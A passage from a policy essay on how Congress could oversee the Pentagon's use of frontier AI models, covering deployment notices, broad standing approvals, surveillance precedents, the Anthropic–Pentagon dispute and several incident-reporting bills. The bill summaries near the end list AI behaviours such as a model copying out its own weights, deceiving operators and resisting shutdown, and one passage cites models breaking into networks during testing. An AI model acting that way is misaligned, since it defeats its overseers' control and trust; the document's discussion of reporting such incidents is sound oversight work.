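Officials often describe a model's autonomy with a vague phrase such as "human in the loop". The notice should list the steps the model performs without a person and state how long reviewers have for each recommendation. Schiff's bill suggests testing whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the system's recommendations. A committee should worry if officers spend 20 seconds on each building and reject one recommendation in a thousand, no matter how many approvals the procedure requires.

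A notice should cover the model's usage limits, but only those relevant to the use in question. Developers write rules on how customers may use their models, and they train the models to refuse some requests. A government version may drop some of these limits, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" makes that more likely. A senator who had tried only the public version could easily assume that the military's version would refuse to suggest targets.

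The notice should include failure rates, which the committees need more than anything else on this list and which officials will probably be most reluctant to provide. It should give separate rates for the conditions and mistakes that matter most, along with the rate for people doing the same job. An overall figure for Maven's early accuracy with tanks would have hidden how badly it did in snow. Schiff's bill would require reports twice a year that include failure modes, the ways systems go wrong, but a list of failure modes does not show how often they occur.

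A notice that gives a model's failure rate should also give a rough estimate of how much the model will be used, because the number of mistakes depends on both. If 2% of a model's recommendations are wrong, 50 recommendations a week will include an average of one mistake a week, and 400 a day will include eight a day.

The last missing item is the conditions under which the department would stop using the system. Gillibrand's bill requires the department to define the circumstances in which operators must shut a system down, so officials would only have to copy them into the notice. A committee can check a specific condition a year later. A promise to stop if the commander loses confidence is much less useful, since by then the commander may depend on the system. Firm rules are hard to write, though. Schiff's bill would require the secretary to immediately stop using any system he can't confirm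 is compliant, but it also lets him submit a justification for continuing to use it.

### Two notices for the same assistant

Suppose that the command in the hypothetical case spends two weeks testing the assistant and notifies Congress on April 20, 15 days before its officers start to use it. Here is a vague notice:

> The Department will begin operational use of an AI decision-support application at a military command. The application helps trained personnel process intelligence and supports planning and targeting. It has completed testing and evaluation appropriate to its intended use. Qualified intelligence personnel operate the application. Users review all outputs, which may contain errors, and will return to existing procedures if the application becomes unavailable. Commanders remain accountable for all decisions on the use of force.

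And here is an informative one, with invented figures:

> On May 5, thirty officers at the command will start using an assistant that reads intelligence summaries and lists buildings that may be military targets, with reasons. It runs on Company Y's Model X, version 4.1, which also writes the summaries. It can search the target database but cannot change it. We expect about 80 entries a day. An officer will check each entry against recent images and the list of protected sites, and a commander must approve any strike. Our own testers tried the assistant on 600 buildings from past operations. It listed 270 of the 300 military buildings. It also listed 12 of the 300 civilian buildings, while officers working without it listed 15. However, it listed 6 of the 40 medical sites, and the officers listed only 2. We have not tested it on summaries more than 30 days old, and it will not use them. Company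 Y has removed the model's usual refusal to suggest targets. The command's lawyer approved this use on condition that officers make every check described above. The director of operations can switch the assistant off, and will if officers find two medical sites on its list in one week or if Company Y changes the model. Officers would then compile the list by hand.

A department lawyer could plausibly argue that the vague notice satisfies every item on Gillibrand's list, but its readers could not tell whether the application sorts reports or selects buildings to bomb. They also would not know whose model it uses, what the testers found, whether a lawyer had reviewed it, or who could stop it.

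A member of staff could read the informative notice in about two minutes and use it to test some of the claims in it. With 80 entries a day and 30 officers, for instance, each officer would examine fewer than three entries a day, so the promised checks look feasible. But the notice gives the lawyer's conclusion without the reasoning, and it leaves unclear whether the testers used summaries written by the model, mistakes included, or cleaner ones written by human analysts. It also doesn't explain why the model ranks one building above another, which probably nobody at the command could do.

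An informative notice takes longer to prepare, mainly because somebody has to test the system first. In an emergency, officials may have to write to Congress before they have any results. They could then write "we have not tested this", which would be more useful to a committee than a vague notice.

### Who can read it

Some of the problems in the informative notice are visible only to a reader who knows a little statistics. The assistant wrongly listed 4% of the civilian buildings in the test, where half of the buildings were military. In a real city nearly all buildings are civilian, so the same error rate would make a larger share of the list wrong. If a day's summaries mention 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are military, then at the test's rates the assistant would list 45 of the military buildings and 38 of the 950 civilian ones, and almost half of its list would be wrong.

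The stopping condition also looks odd. In the test, the assistant listed 15% of the medical sites. If the summaries mention ten medical sites a day, one or two will appear on the list each day, and the director should have to switch the assistant off within two days. Either the command has not done this calculation or it does not expect its officers to notice the mistakes. A committee would want to know which before May 5.

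Patel doubts whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate such information even if they receive it, and asks whether they would need case studies or simulations. A few real entries from the tests, including one the model got wrong and its stated reasons, would help readers with no technical training and take the department almost no work to provide.

A standard format would also help staff compare notices. The notices could use the measures in the section 1533 assessment framework, which GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes as standardised, so that the committees would not have to learn a new set each time. Someone would still have to spot when a measure is misleading.

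Each notice should also make sense by itself. According to The Legal 500, the leadership and membership of the defence committees will change significantly in the next Congress. New members will not have attended earlier briefings, so a notice that only refers to "the system previously briefed" would be of little use to them.

### Classified annexes and public summaries

Gillibrand's bill does not specify whether a deployment notice should be classified. The existing notice about waivers for autonomous weapons has a sensible format, with an unclassified main text and an optional classified annex. But when the secretary asks Congress to allow a banned autonomous weapon, her bill requires a classified annex containing everything of substance, including the military need, the operating limits, the legal opinion and the safeguards against unintended escalation. Members would then have to vote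 publicly on the joint resolution without being able to disclose their reasons.

The waiver format would suit the assistant better. The unclassified part could disclose that the command uses Model X to suggest targets, that its own testers have examined the assistant, that a commander approves every strike, and that the director of operations can switch the assistant off. Failure rates, data sources and the exact stopping conditions could go in the annex.

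The department could publish the unclassified part of a notice within 30 days of submitting it. Foushee's amendment would set the same deadline for the secretary, who would have to review the risks of the department's advanced AI, report to Congress, and then publish an unclassified summary.

Patel doubts that agencies will volunteer much, and she warns that general explanations of how they use AI could be boilerplate. But Congress has forced them to disclose secrets before. It required the executive to review for release the significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees surveillance for intelligence purposes. The government released redacted versions, and the public learned how certain surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Patel infers that agencies could release more about their AI than people commonly assume.

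She also proposed publishing summaries of the annual inventories of high-impact AI systems that President Biden's 2024 memorandum required from national security agencies. Domestic agencies already publish something similar for some of their systems. President Trump has since replaced that memorandum, so Congress would have to require the inventories by law to ensure they continue.

### Military and commercial secrets

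The risk that this much detail could help an enemy is a good reason to classify it, but a weaker reason to withhold it from the committees, which already receive notices of lethal raids and cyberattacks. Failure rates by weather or type of building would show an enemy where to hide. If an enemy knew the stopping condition, such as two medical sites in a week, it could try to get two onto the list to shut the assistant down. A fuller notice would also do more damage if it leaked, so officials should leave out anything the committees don't need, such as the names of intelligence sources.

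Gillibrand's bill requires procedures to protect developers' trade secrets and other proprietary information in incident reports, but not in deployment notices. Congress could easily extend the procedures to notices. Few of the items above are trade secrets anyway. A model's name is usually public, and a committee doesn't need its source code or weights to judge a deployment.

Poor test results are more awkward to include, because a rival could use them to win the next contract. A developer might reasonably complain if the department tested an old version or set the model up badly. Foushee's amendment would let a company respond before the department formally declares its system an unacceptable risk to human control. Congress could similarly give developers a few days to correct factual errors in a notice, without letting them remove figures merely because they are embarrassing.

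## Broad standing authorisations

A standing authorisation approves a whole class of future uses, often without an end date, so later uses need no new decision. Even a detailed notice to Congress goes out of date if such an approval lets officials later do much more than the notice describes without writing again.

For a frontier model, it could take any of these forms:

- A senior official approves a category of uses, such as AI support for lethal targeting, and commands then start individual uses without asking again.
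- A developer signs a contract that lets the government use its model for anything lawful.
- A president signs a broad covert action finding, and the CIA carries out many activities under it, sometimes for years.
- An official waives a ban or a review for a fixed period, and may renew the waiver.

Congress can make the approval, the finding or the waiver trigger a duty to notify, because each is a government decision with a date. The contract is different because it gives a company's permission, and a company that gives permission in advance loses the chance to hear about a new use and object to it.

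### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic had refused to give up its limits, but in spring 2026 Google agreed to "all lawful use" of Gemini, including in classified settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google also agreed to adjust the model's safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety settings. This comparison relies on press reports and the companies' descriptions of their contracts.

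Both companies say they oppose AI for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons without human oversight. But Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Limiting a contract to "lawful" uses adds almost no restriction, because the department already had to obey the law. A committee notified that Gemini was available for all lawful uses could rule out only unlawful ones. The uses covered can also change without an amendment to the contract. The contract would stop covering the choice of nuclear targets if Congress banned AI from that task, and it would cover more surveillance if government lawyers adopted a looser reading of surveillance law, which might be secret.

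### How a committee's knowledge goes out of date

The argument against broad authorisations runs as follows:

1. A committee learns from a notice only if the notice narrows down what may follow.
2. People can turn a general-purpose model to many tasks under a broad approval.
3. A later task within the approval requires no new notice.
4. The committee's knowledge therefore goes out of date, even though the department has met its duty.

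Suppose committee staff think a new model on a classified network might do any of ten jobs, from translation to choosing targets. A notice that describes its use only as "decision support" rules out none of them, while one specifying that the model writes summaries and cannot open the target database leaves perhaps three. Even a vague notice helps a committee that had never heard of the model, because members can then ask about it, but only the first such notice has this benefit.

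People will almost certainly use one model for many tasks, because the administration wants them to. The White House memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to share their AI "to support multiple missions where possible" and gave them 120 days to start joint exchanges of models and data. A model that the defence committees first heard of as a Pentagon logistics tool could therefore be used by an intelligence agency that other committees oversee.

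Congress decides whether a later task requires a notice. Gillibrand's bill, read literally, requires one only for the first deployment in a category, so the argument applies fully to the bill. The argument applies less to covert action, because the president must report significant new undertakings under an existing finding. It is therefore strong against a broad approval with no duty to report changes, but it doesn't show that every broad approval is a mistake.

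Members can also keep up by asking questions, and the annual briefing in Gillibrand's bill would give them a chance to do so. But they would have little reason to ask about targeting if the only notice they had received described using AI to write summaries.

### The September 2001 finding

On September 17, 2001, six days after al-Qaeda's attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. He did so in a memorandum of notification, which changes an earlier covert action finding. The memorandum, described in the Senate intelligence committee's 2014 summary of its study of CIA detention, let the agency decide whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long, and did not mention interrogation.

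The CIA later built an interrogation programme that included waterboarding. According to the committee, its leaders first heard about the harsh techniques in September 2002, after the agency had used them. The other members first heard on September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. The CIA disputed many of the committee's conclusions.

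In 2010 Congress tightened the covert action statute, adding the factors for deciding whether an undertaking is significant enough to report.

The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. A secret detention programme needs buildings, legal opinions and the consent of foreign governments, so senior officials knew about this one and chose to tell very few legislators, whereas an analyst can give a model a new task in an afternoon without a superior noticing. A stricter duty to report might have been enough in 2002 if officials had obeyed it. For AI, the department would also have to monitor its own staff closely enough to learn about the new uses it must report.

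### The 2001 force authorisation

Congress passed the authorisation for the use of military force on September 14, 2001, with one dissenting vote. It let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. The text names no country or group and has no expiry date.

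Successive administrations read the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to cover al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the text. By 2016, presidents had cited it in connection with activities in 14 countries, according to a count by the Congressional Research Service. The Obama administration also relied on it to fight the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001 and had broken with al-Qaeda by the time the campaign began.

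Legislators had written this authorisation but still lost track of whom the country was fighting. At a hearing in May 2013, Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had to ask Pentagon officials for a list of the groups it covered. In December 2019 Congress required a regular report to include such a list.

An approval for AI is less serious than the 2001 law in one respect, because it gives nobody a new legal power to kill, but its use may be harder to track. Before US forces could attack a new group under the 2001 law, government lawyers had to conclude that the law covered that group, and Congress could demand to see their conclusion. Users can ask a model to do something new without anyone reaching a formal conclusion first, unless a law or department rule requires one.

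### Yearly approval of surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the closest precedent, because one approval covered a huge number of small decisions by analysts. From 2008 until June 2026, it let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification setting out how agencies would choose targets, protect information about Americans and search what they had collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, could demand corrections or approve the certification for up to a year.

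Agencies then picked the targets themselves. They collected the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The FISA Court had been approving the NSA's "upstream" collection, which takes data from the cables that carry internet traffic, without understanding it. The government first gave the court an accurate account in May 2011, almost three years after the law passed. The NSA was collecting bundles of messages, some of which had nothing to do with a target. That October, the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2011) held that the agency had acquired tens of thousands of entirely domestic communications, and that its rules for protecting Americans fell short of both the statute and the Constitution. *The NSA Documents, Part II* (Wittes and Bateman, 2013) notes that Judge John Bates also doubted the accuracy of several government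 statements.

A software feature caused a similar problem more recently. On March 17, 2026, the court objected to filters that let analysts pick out Americans' communications from the collected data. Since 2024 the law had required sign-off, a written justification and a record for such searches, but analysts could use the filters without any of them, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The ruling was still secret in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline for releasing it or a summary, so the accounts may be wrong in places. If they are right, a new tool changed what analysts could do under an existing approval and let them bypass the record-keeping rules. The assistant in the hypothetical case does much the same by turning a summarising model into a source of targets.

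Both problems came before the court when the government needed a new yearly approval, which is good evidence for expiry dates. Less encouragingly, the court still authorised another year of collection in March.

Section 702 was easier to supervise than a frontier model would be. It had one function, collecting communications, and every target had to be a foreigner abroad. A judge also had to approve each renewal, whereas no judge would review an AI approval under the Gillibrand or Slotkin bills.

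### The case for broad approvals

The Pentagon fields most of its equipment under general approvals. After it tests a new missile and reviews its legality, commanders can fire the missile at whatever the rules of engagement allow, without notifying Congress of each new kind of target. Planners have also used spreadsheets to organise target lists for decades without any committee asking to be notified.

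Comparing frontier AI to a missile or a spreadsheet justifies a broad approval for office work better than one for targeting. A missile does the same thing every time, so legislators who know that the Army has bought it know roughly what it will do. A spreadsheet is more versatile, but it doesn't recommend targets.

Commanders also need flexibility because they cannot foresee every use. In May, Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited the need for autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth went further in his January strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, telling the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh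 the risks of imperfect alignment".

A planner who discovers that a model can sort reports of mines should not have to wait for approval from Washington before using it, but notifying Congress a few days later would not delay the planner. Approvals should be broad enough that forces don't have to keep stopping to reapply, but this need for flexibility is a poor reason to leave Congress uninformed. Michael also expects the policy to change more often than it used to. If he is right, an approval with no end date will soon rest on a policy that the department has abandoned.

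The objection that nobody will read repeated notices has some merit. In October 2017, after militants killed four American soldiers in Niger, Senator Lindsey Graham, a member of the Armed Services Committee, said he had not known that the United States had 1,000 troops there. The president had reported about 645 troops in Niger to Congress that June, but in a routine War Powers letter that covered many countries, where the figure was easy to miss. Congress could reasonably conclude that it needs fewer and more distinctive notices about AI, but it would be odd to conclude that one notice sent years earlier is enough.

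### Expiry and the Slotkin waiver

Slotkin's bill shows how an expiry date could work. The defence secretary may waive its limits on autonomous weapons for a particular system for up to one year. Under the U.S. Senate text, he may renew the waiver any number of times, for up to a year each time. He cannot delegate the decision.

To renew a waiver, he must certify again that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system errs no more often than trained humans. The notice must state the period and area of intended use and include test results, so a committee would know a good deal about what might follow.

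The White House already imposes similar terms on agencies. Its June memorandum directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, but lets agency heads grant exceptions for up to a year. Agency heads must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and cannot leave this to a deputy. The administration would therefore struggle to argue that yearly limits and personal responsibility are unworkable.

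Slotkin's waiver covers only autonomous weapons. If the same terms applied to the target-listing assistant, the secretary could argue that it met the standard, because in the invented test it made slightly fewer mistakes with civilian buildings than officers working without it. But it also wrongly listed three times as many medical sites as they did. If a year of real use showed the same pattern, he would have to decide whether he could honestly sign again, whereas an approval with no end date might never require him to review the results.

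The expiry date would achieve almost nothing if waivers renewed automatically unless somebody objected. Slotkin's bill doesn't allow that, but a secretary could routinely sign last year's text with a new date. Presidents have done something like this with national emergencies, which lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 40 years later.

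The wording of Slotkin's bill makes the habit easier to form. The five-day deadline for notices applies to new waivers and substantial changes to the system, but does not mention renewals. On a narrow reading, a renewal needs only the short certification. However, the clause on what a notice must contain refers to the paragraph that covers both waivers and renewals, so Slotkin may have meant each renewal to come with a full set of test results.

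The table shows what the committees would receive about one weapon over five years if nobody changed it substantially.

| Rule | What happens each year | What the committees receive in five years |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | Nothing | One full notice |
| Automatic renewal | Nothing, unless somebody objects | One full notice |
| Slotkin bill, narrow reading | The secretary certifies the two conditions again | One full notice and four short certifications |
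| Slotkin bill, broad reading | The secretary certifies again and sends the full contents | Five full notices |
| Renewal only with new evidence | The secretary also sends the past year's test results and record of use | Five full notices, four of them with a record of use |

The requirement for new evidence would do the most to stop routine renewals, because the secretary would need new test results each time and couldn't just repeat a sentence about extraordinary circumstances. The Pentagon's independent testing office could confirm the results, which would partly make up for the lack of a judge.

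Congress could also cap the number of renewals and require a vote after that, but forces could then lose a reliable system over an unrelated political dispute. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. According to IBTimes UK, Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte was acting director of national intelligence, and Trump has since tied renewal to an elections bill.

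The lapse of section 702 also shows why a law should specify what happens to existing approvals when it expires. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the court's March certifications stay valid until March 2027 even without the statute. Defense One (2026) reported uncertainty over whether agencies could keep adding new foreign targets under them. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the current intelligence director, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial drop in collection. In practice, the certifications let agencies keep collecting for most of another year after the lapse.

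Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules Congress writes for autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that legislators have to revisit them. If such a law lapsed, its notification duties could lapse too while the weapons stayed in service. Under the surveillance law, the court keeps its oversight powers for as long as the old certifications last, which avoids this problem. An AI law should likewise keep the duty to notify in force until the last approval granted under the law has ended.

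### Narrower approvals, fresh notices and totals

A committee can judge how broad an approval is only if it has the text. For military operations, the text is often an execute order, which directs forces to begin an operation. The House defence bill would withhold the defence secretary's travel money until he certifies that the department is reporting these orders to Congress, according to a summary by House Armed Services Committee Democrats. The condition is presumably there because the department has not been reporting the orders as it should. A similar rule for AI approvals would let committee staff compare what a notice describes with what officials have allowed.

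Congress could also narrow the approvals. The Senate text of Gillibrand's bill puts intelligence fusion and target recommendation in one category. If the law separated them, an approval to combine intelligence reports would not cover recommending targets. Section 1533 already requires the department to set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, with levels of assessment based on risk. The department could use that process to send a notice after each approval above a certain level.

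Approvals can be too narrow, however. Without section 702, the government would generally have to apply to the court for each target, with sworn facts about that target. It could do this for hundreds of people but hardly for hundreds of thousands. If analysts needed approval for every new assistant, many would stop experimenting and others would stop mentioning what they had built.

Requiring a new notice after a significant change avoids most of this trouble and seems the best single remedy for uses that change gradually. Nobody has to reapply while the use stays the same, and legislators have more reason to read a notice that arrives only when something has changed. In the hypothetical case, the command would have to send a notice in April, when officers started nominating targets from the assistant's list.

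The law must specify what officials should compare a changed system with. Suppose the assistant wrongly lists 4% of civilian buildings, each monthly update adds half a percentage point, and a rise of two points requires a notice. If officials compare each version with the previous one, they will never send a notice, even though the rate will reach 10% after a year. If they compare it with the version in the last notice, they will send one after the fourth update, when the rate reaches 6%. Slotkin's bill handles this well because it compares a modified weapon with the uses the secretary has already waived. A renewal might reset the comparison, so the renewal papers should also show how far the system has changed since the original waiver.

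Officials may still miss a change, particularly if an analyst made it without telling anyone. The department could help the committees catch it by reporting periodic totals, such as how many entries a model contributed to target lists each quarter. If the assistant went into service on May 5 and produced 80 entries a day, the figure would be zero for the first quarter and about 4,500 for the second. Committee staff would see the jump even if the command had never sent a notice. They could learn much less from Maven's daily token count, because that total mixes recruitment with targeting.

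Totals can also mislead, because they depend on what officials choose to count. When analysts used filters to find Americans' messages, they did not log this as searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the government could therefore leave it out of audits and the annual count. Eight days after the court's ruling, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance on searches of Americans at 98.9%, which may have been accurate for the searches the FBI had recorded. The department should therefore count AI use from automatic logs of what each model produced and where the output went. If it relied on analysts' descriptions of their own tools, the quarterly report could list the assistant's 4,500 targets as summaries.

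## What developers can and must report

The notices discussed so far would all come from the government, which decides for itself what it has to report. The company that built the model could give Congress a second account. But while a developer usually knows its model well, it has very little information about how the military uses it.

### What a developer can see

When a business uses a frontier model over the internet, the developer can normally log its requests, scan them for misuse and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. On a classified network, the developer can do almost none of this. Anthropic has told the courts that once Claude is running there through a partner's platform, the company cannot access the model, see how people use it or enforce its usage policy. It can influence Claude only beforehand, by training it and choosing what to supply.

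Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. An appeals court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. Updates also matter for reporting, because a developer knows when it has supplied a new version, even if it never learns what that version is for.

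Security clearances solve only part of the problem. Anthropic obtained Top Secret clearances for the company and some of its staff after 18 months of vetting. But a clearance only makes a person eligible to receive secrets, and officials still share only what each person's job requires. An engineer who sees something alarming at a military site generally can't describe it to a chief executive who has no clearance.

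Intermediaries further separate developers from the use of their models, which is why Anthropic had to ask Palantir about the Maduro raid. Palantir presumably knows which model powers which function in Maven, but it may not be able to see individual targets.

Developers do learn something when a customer complains. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also mentions that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation as a breach of its terms, so somebody must have told the company about it. A developer that depends on complaints and disclosures like these will hear more often about tasks a model refuses than about tasks it performs badly without anyone noticing.

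In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision and he thought that principle had been obeyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reasonably objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have been relying on the rule that a commander must approve each strike, but that rule is poor evidence of what people did on a day when US forces hit about 1,000 targets. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, warned that at such speeds human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

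A law requiring Anthropic to explain Claude's part in the Minab strike would therefore have produced no answer. The company could have reported which versions it had supplied and when. That would have narrowed down the models available to Maven's users, but not shown which one was used.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's early work for the department was under a usage policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic says that officials first asked it to allow all lawful uses during negotiations in September 2025 to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Congressional Research Service presents the demand as a result of Anthropic's inquiry about the military's use of Claude, which press reports connect with the Maduro raid. If Anthropic's date is right, the demand came months before the raid, though the inquiry may well have hardened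 the department's position.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On February 27, the day of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company's products from its contracts. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months.

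Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans. It accepted that military decisions belong to the government, which could choose another supplier.

The government argues that a supplier the military depends on should not have a say in lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a developer creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Officials also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That worry is reasonable for a model trained to refuse certain requests, but it is a weaker argument against a contract term. Anthropic could not enforce the term on a classified network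 and could at most have sued or declined to supply the next version.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe explains that the majority read the second statute as covering risks that involve no malice. The dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent.

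The California victory has therefore not brought Claude back to the Pentagon. The designation upheld in Washington still lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

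In the September ruling, the judges treated Anthropic's objection to a potential operation as part of the evidence that the company posed a risk. If a company can lose its government business partly for raising a concern with its own customer, it will hesitate to take that concern to a congressional committee. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in an October court filing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the decision would let administrations punish "any company that falls out of favor".

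### What senators asked the companies

On March 25, 2026, Senator Mark Warner and five other Democrats, including Gillibrand, Slotkin and Coons, sent letters to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI and other suppliers, asking them to answer nine questions by April 3 (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Three of the questions relate directly to reporting.

The six senators first asked which models the company had made available to the department, in which computing environments and at what levels of classification. They offered to receive secret details by courier. An answer would amount to a rough deployment notice. The senators' request to suppliers suggests that the department had not given them a complete list.

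The senators also asked whether engineers with security clearances who work alongside military users had any way to tell company leaders without clearances about possible misuse. They requested documents as proof.

The senators also asked when a company would tell the relevant committees about "unlawful or unethical use" of its products, and whether its contract limited its freedom to do so. This depends on the question about engineers, because even a company that had promised to report all unlawful use could report none of it if its executives never heard about it.

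Some terms of the Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers are public. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reproduces part of an article in The Intercept that quotes them. The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the department avoid being surprised by the next generation of models. Under the quoted terms, the forecasts go to the department and concern what future models might do, so Congress would not learn from them what current models are doing.

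Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and she would rather rely on independent assessments. She cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Her objection is a good reason to check developers' reports, but it doesn't justify doing without them, since the same disclosures show that developers can be well placed to know about such incidents.

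### Four bills on incidents

Several proposals in Congress would replace such letters with legal duties. They mostly cover incidents such as thefts, break-ins and alarming behaviour by a model.

**The Gillibrand bill.** The U.S. Senate text would make the department add a reporting clause to its contracts with frontier developers. New contracts would include it from 30 days after the bill became law, and the department would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report:

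- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or an attempt by the model itself to copy them out;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information or systems;
- a compromise of the supply chain behind the model;
- tampering with training data, safety filters or similar components.

A company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability, or worrying behaviour that it had not already disclosed, such as deception or a large increase in hacking ability. The defence secretary could add other kinds of incident, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting those. After receiving a report, the department would have seven days to notify the two armed services committees.

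The list covers attacks on the model and misbehaviour by it, but not unlawful use by the department, the subject of the senators' letters. A company must also assess an incident's effect on military missions "to the extent known", but it may know nothing about those missions when its model runs on a classified network.

The clause may also not cover a developer that supplies its model through another company. It applies to an entity that "develops or provides" a frontier model to the department under a contract. If Palantir holds the contract, the duty clearly applies to Palantir, but a developer that supplies Palantir could argue that it has no contract with the department to amend.

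Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29. It handles intermediaries better. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would cover companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department, if they had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. Palantir would appear to be covered because of the models inside Maven.

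These contractors would report their security practices when they bid and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still correct. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), they would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour. The seven days would start when the company discovered that the problem was material, so the company could first spend weeks deciding whether it was material.

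The department would have seven days to pass the most urgent notices to the armed services committees. The Vanguard USA mentions this step only for acute national security risks, so the committees might not automatically receive notices in the slower category.

**The AI Incident Reporting Act.** Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on June 25 as an early-warning system, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report to the Department of Commerce within seven days of learning that a model had, for example, deceived its operators or resisted shutdown. They would also have to report dangerous new capabilities and some near misses.

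Commerce would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, including the chairs of the intelligence committees but nobody from the armed services committees. It would have 48 hours if the risk of serious harm was imminent or continuing, and apparently 30 days otherwise. The 30-day deadline has a drafting problem because it refers to the paragraph on supplemental reports. On a literal reading, Commerce might never have to tell Congress about a first report that was not urgent.

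The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new under secretary of commerce. Such incidents include the theft of weights, loss of control of a model, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The bill excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a lawful air strike that a model had helped to plan would not count as a catastrophe, even if it killed more than 50 people.

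Congress would receive an annual report with anonymous, combined information about these incidents, starting by January 1, 2028. The under secretary would omit anything that could compromise national security. Congress would also receive each order Commerce issued under its emergency power to restrict a model, so it would learn of those restrictions sooner, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

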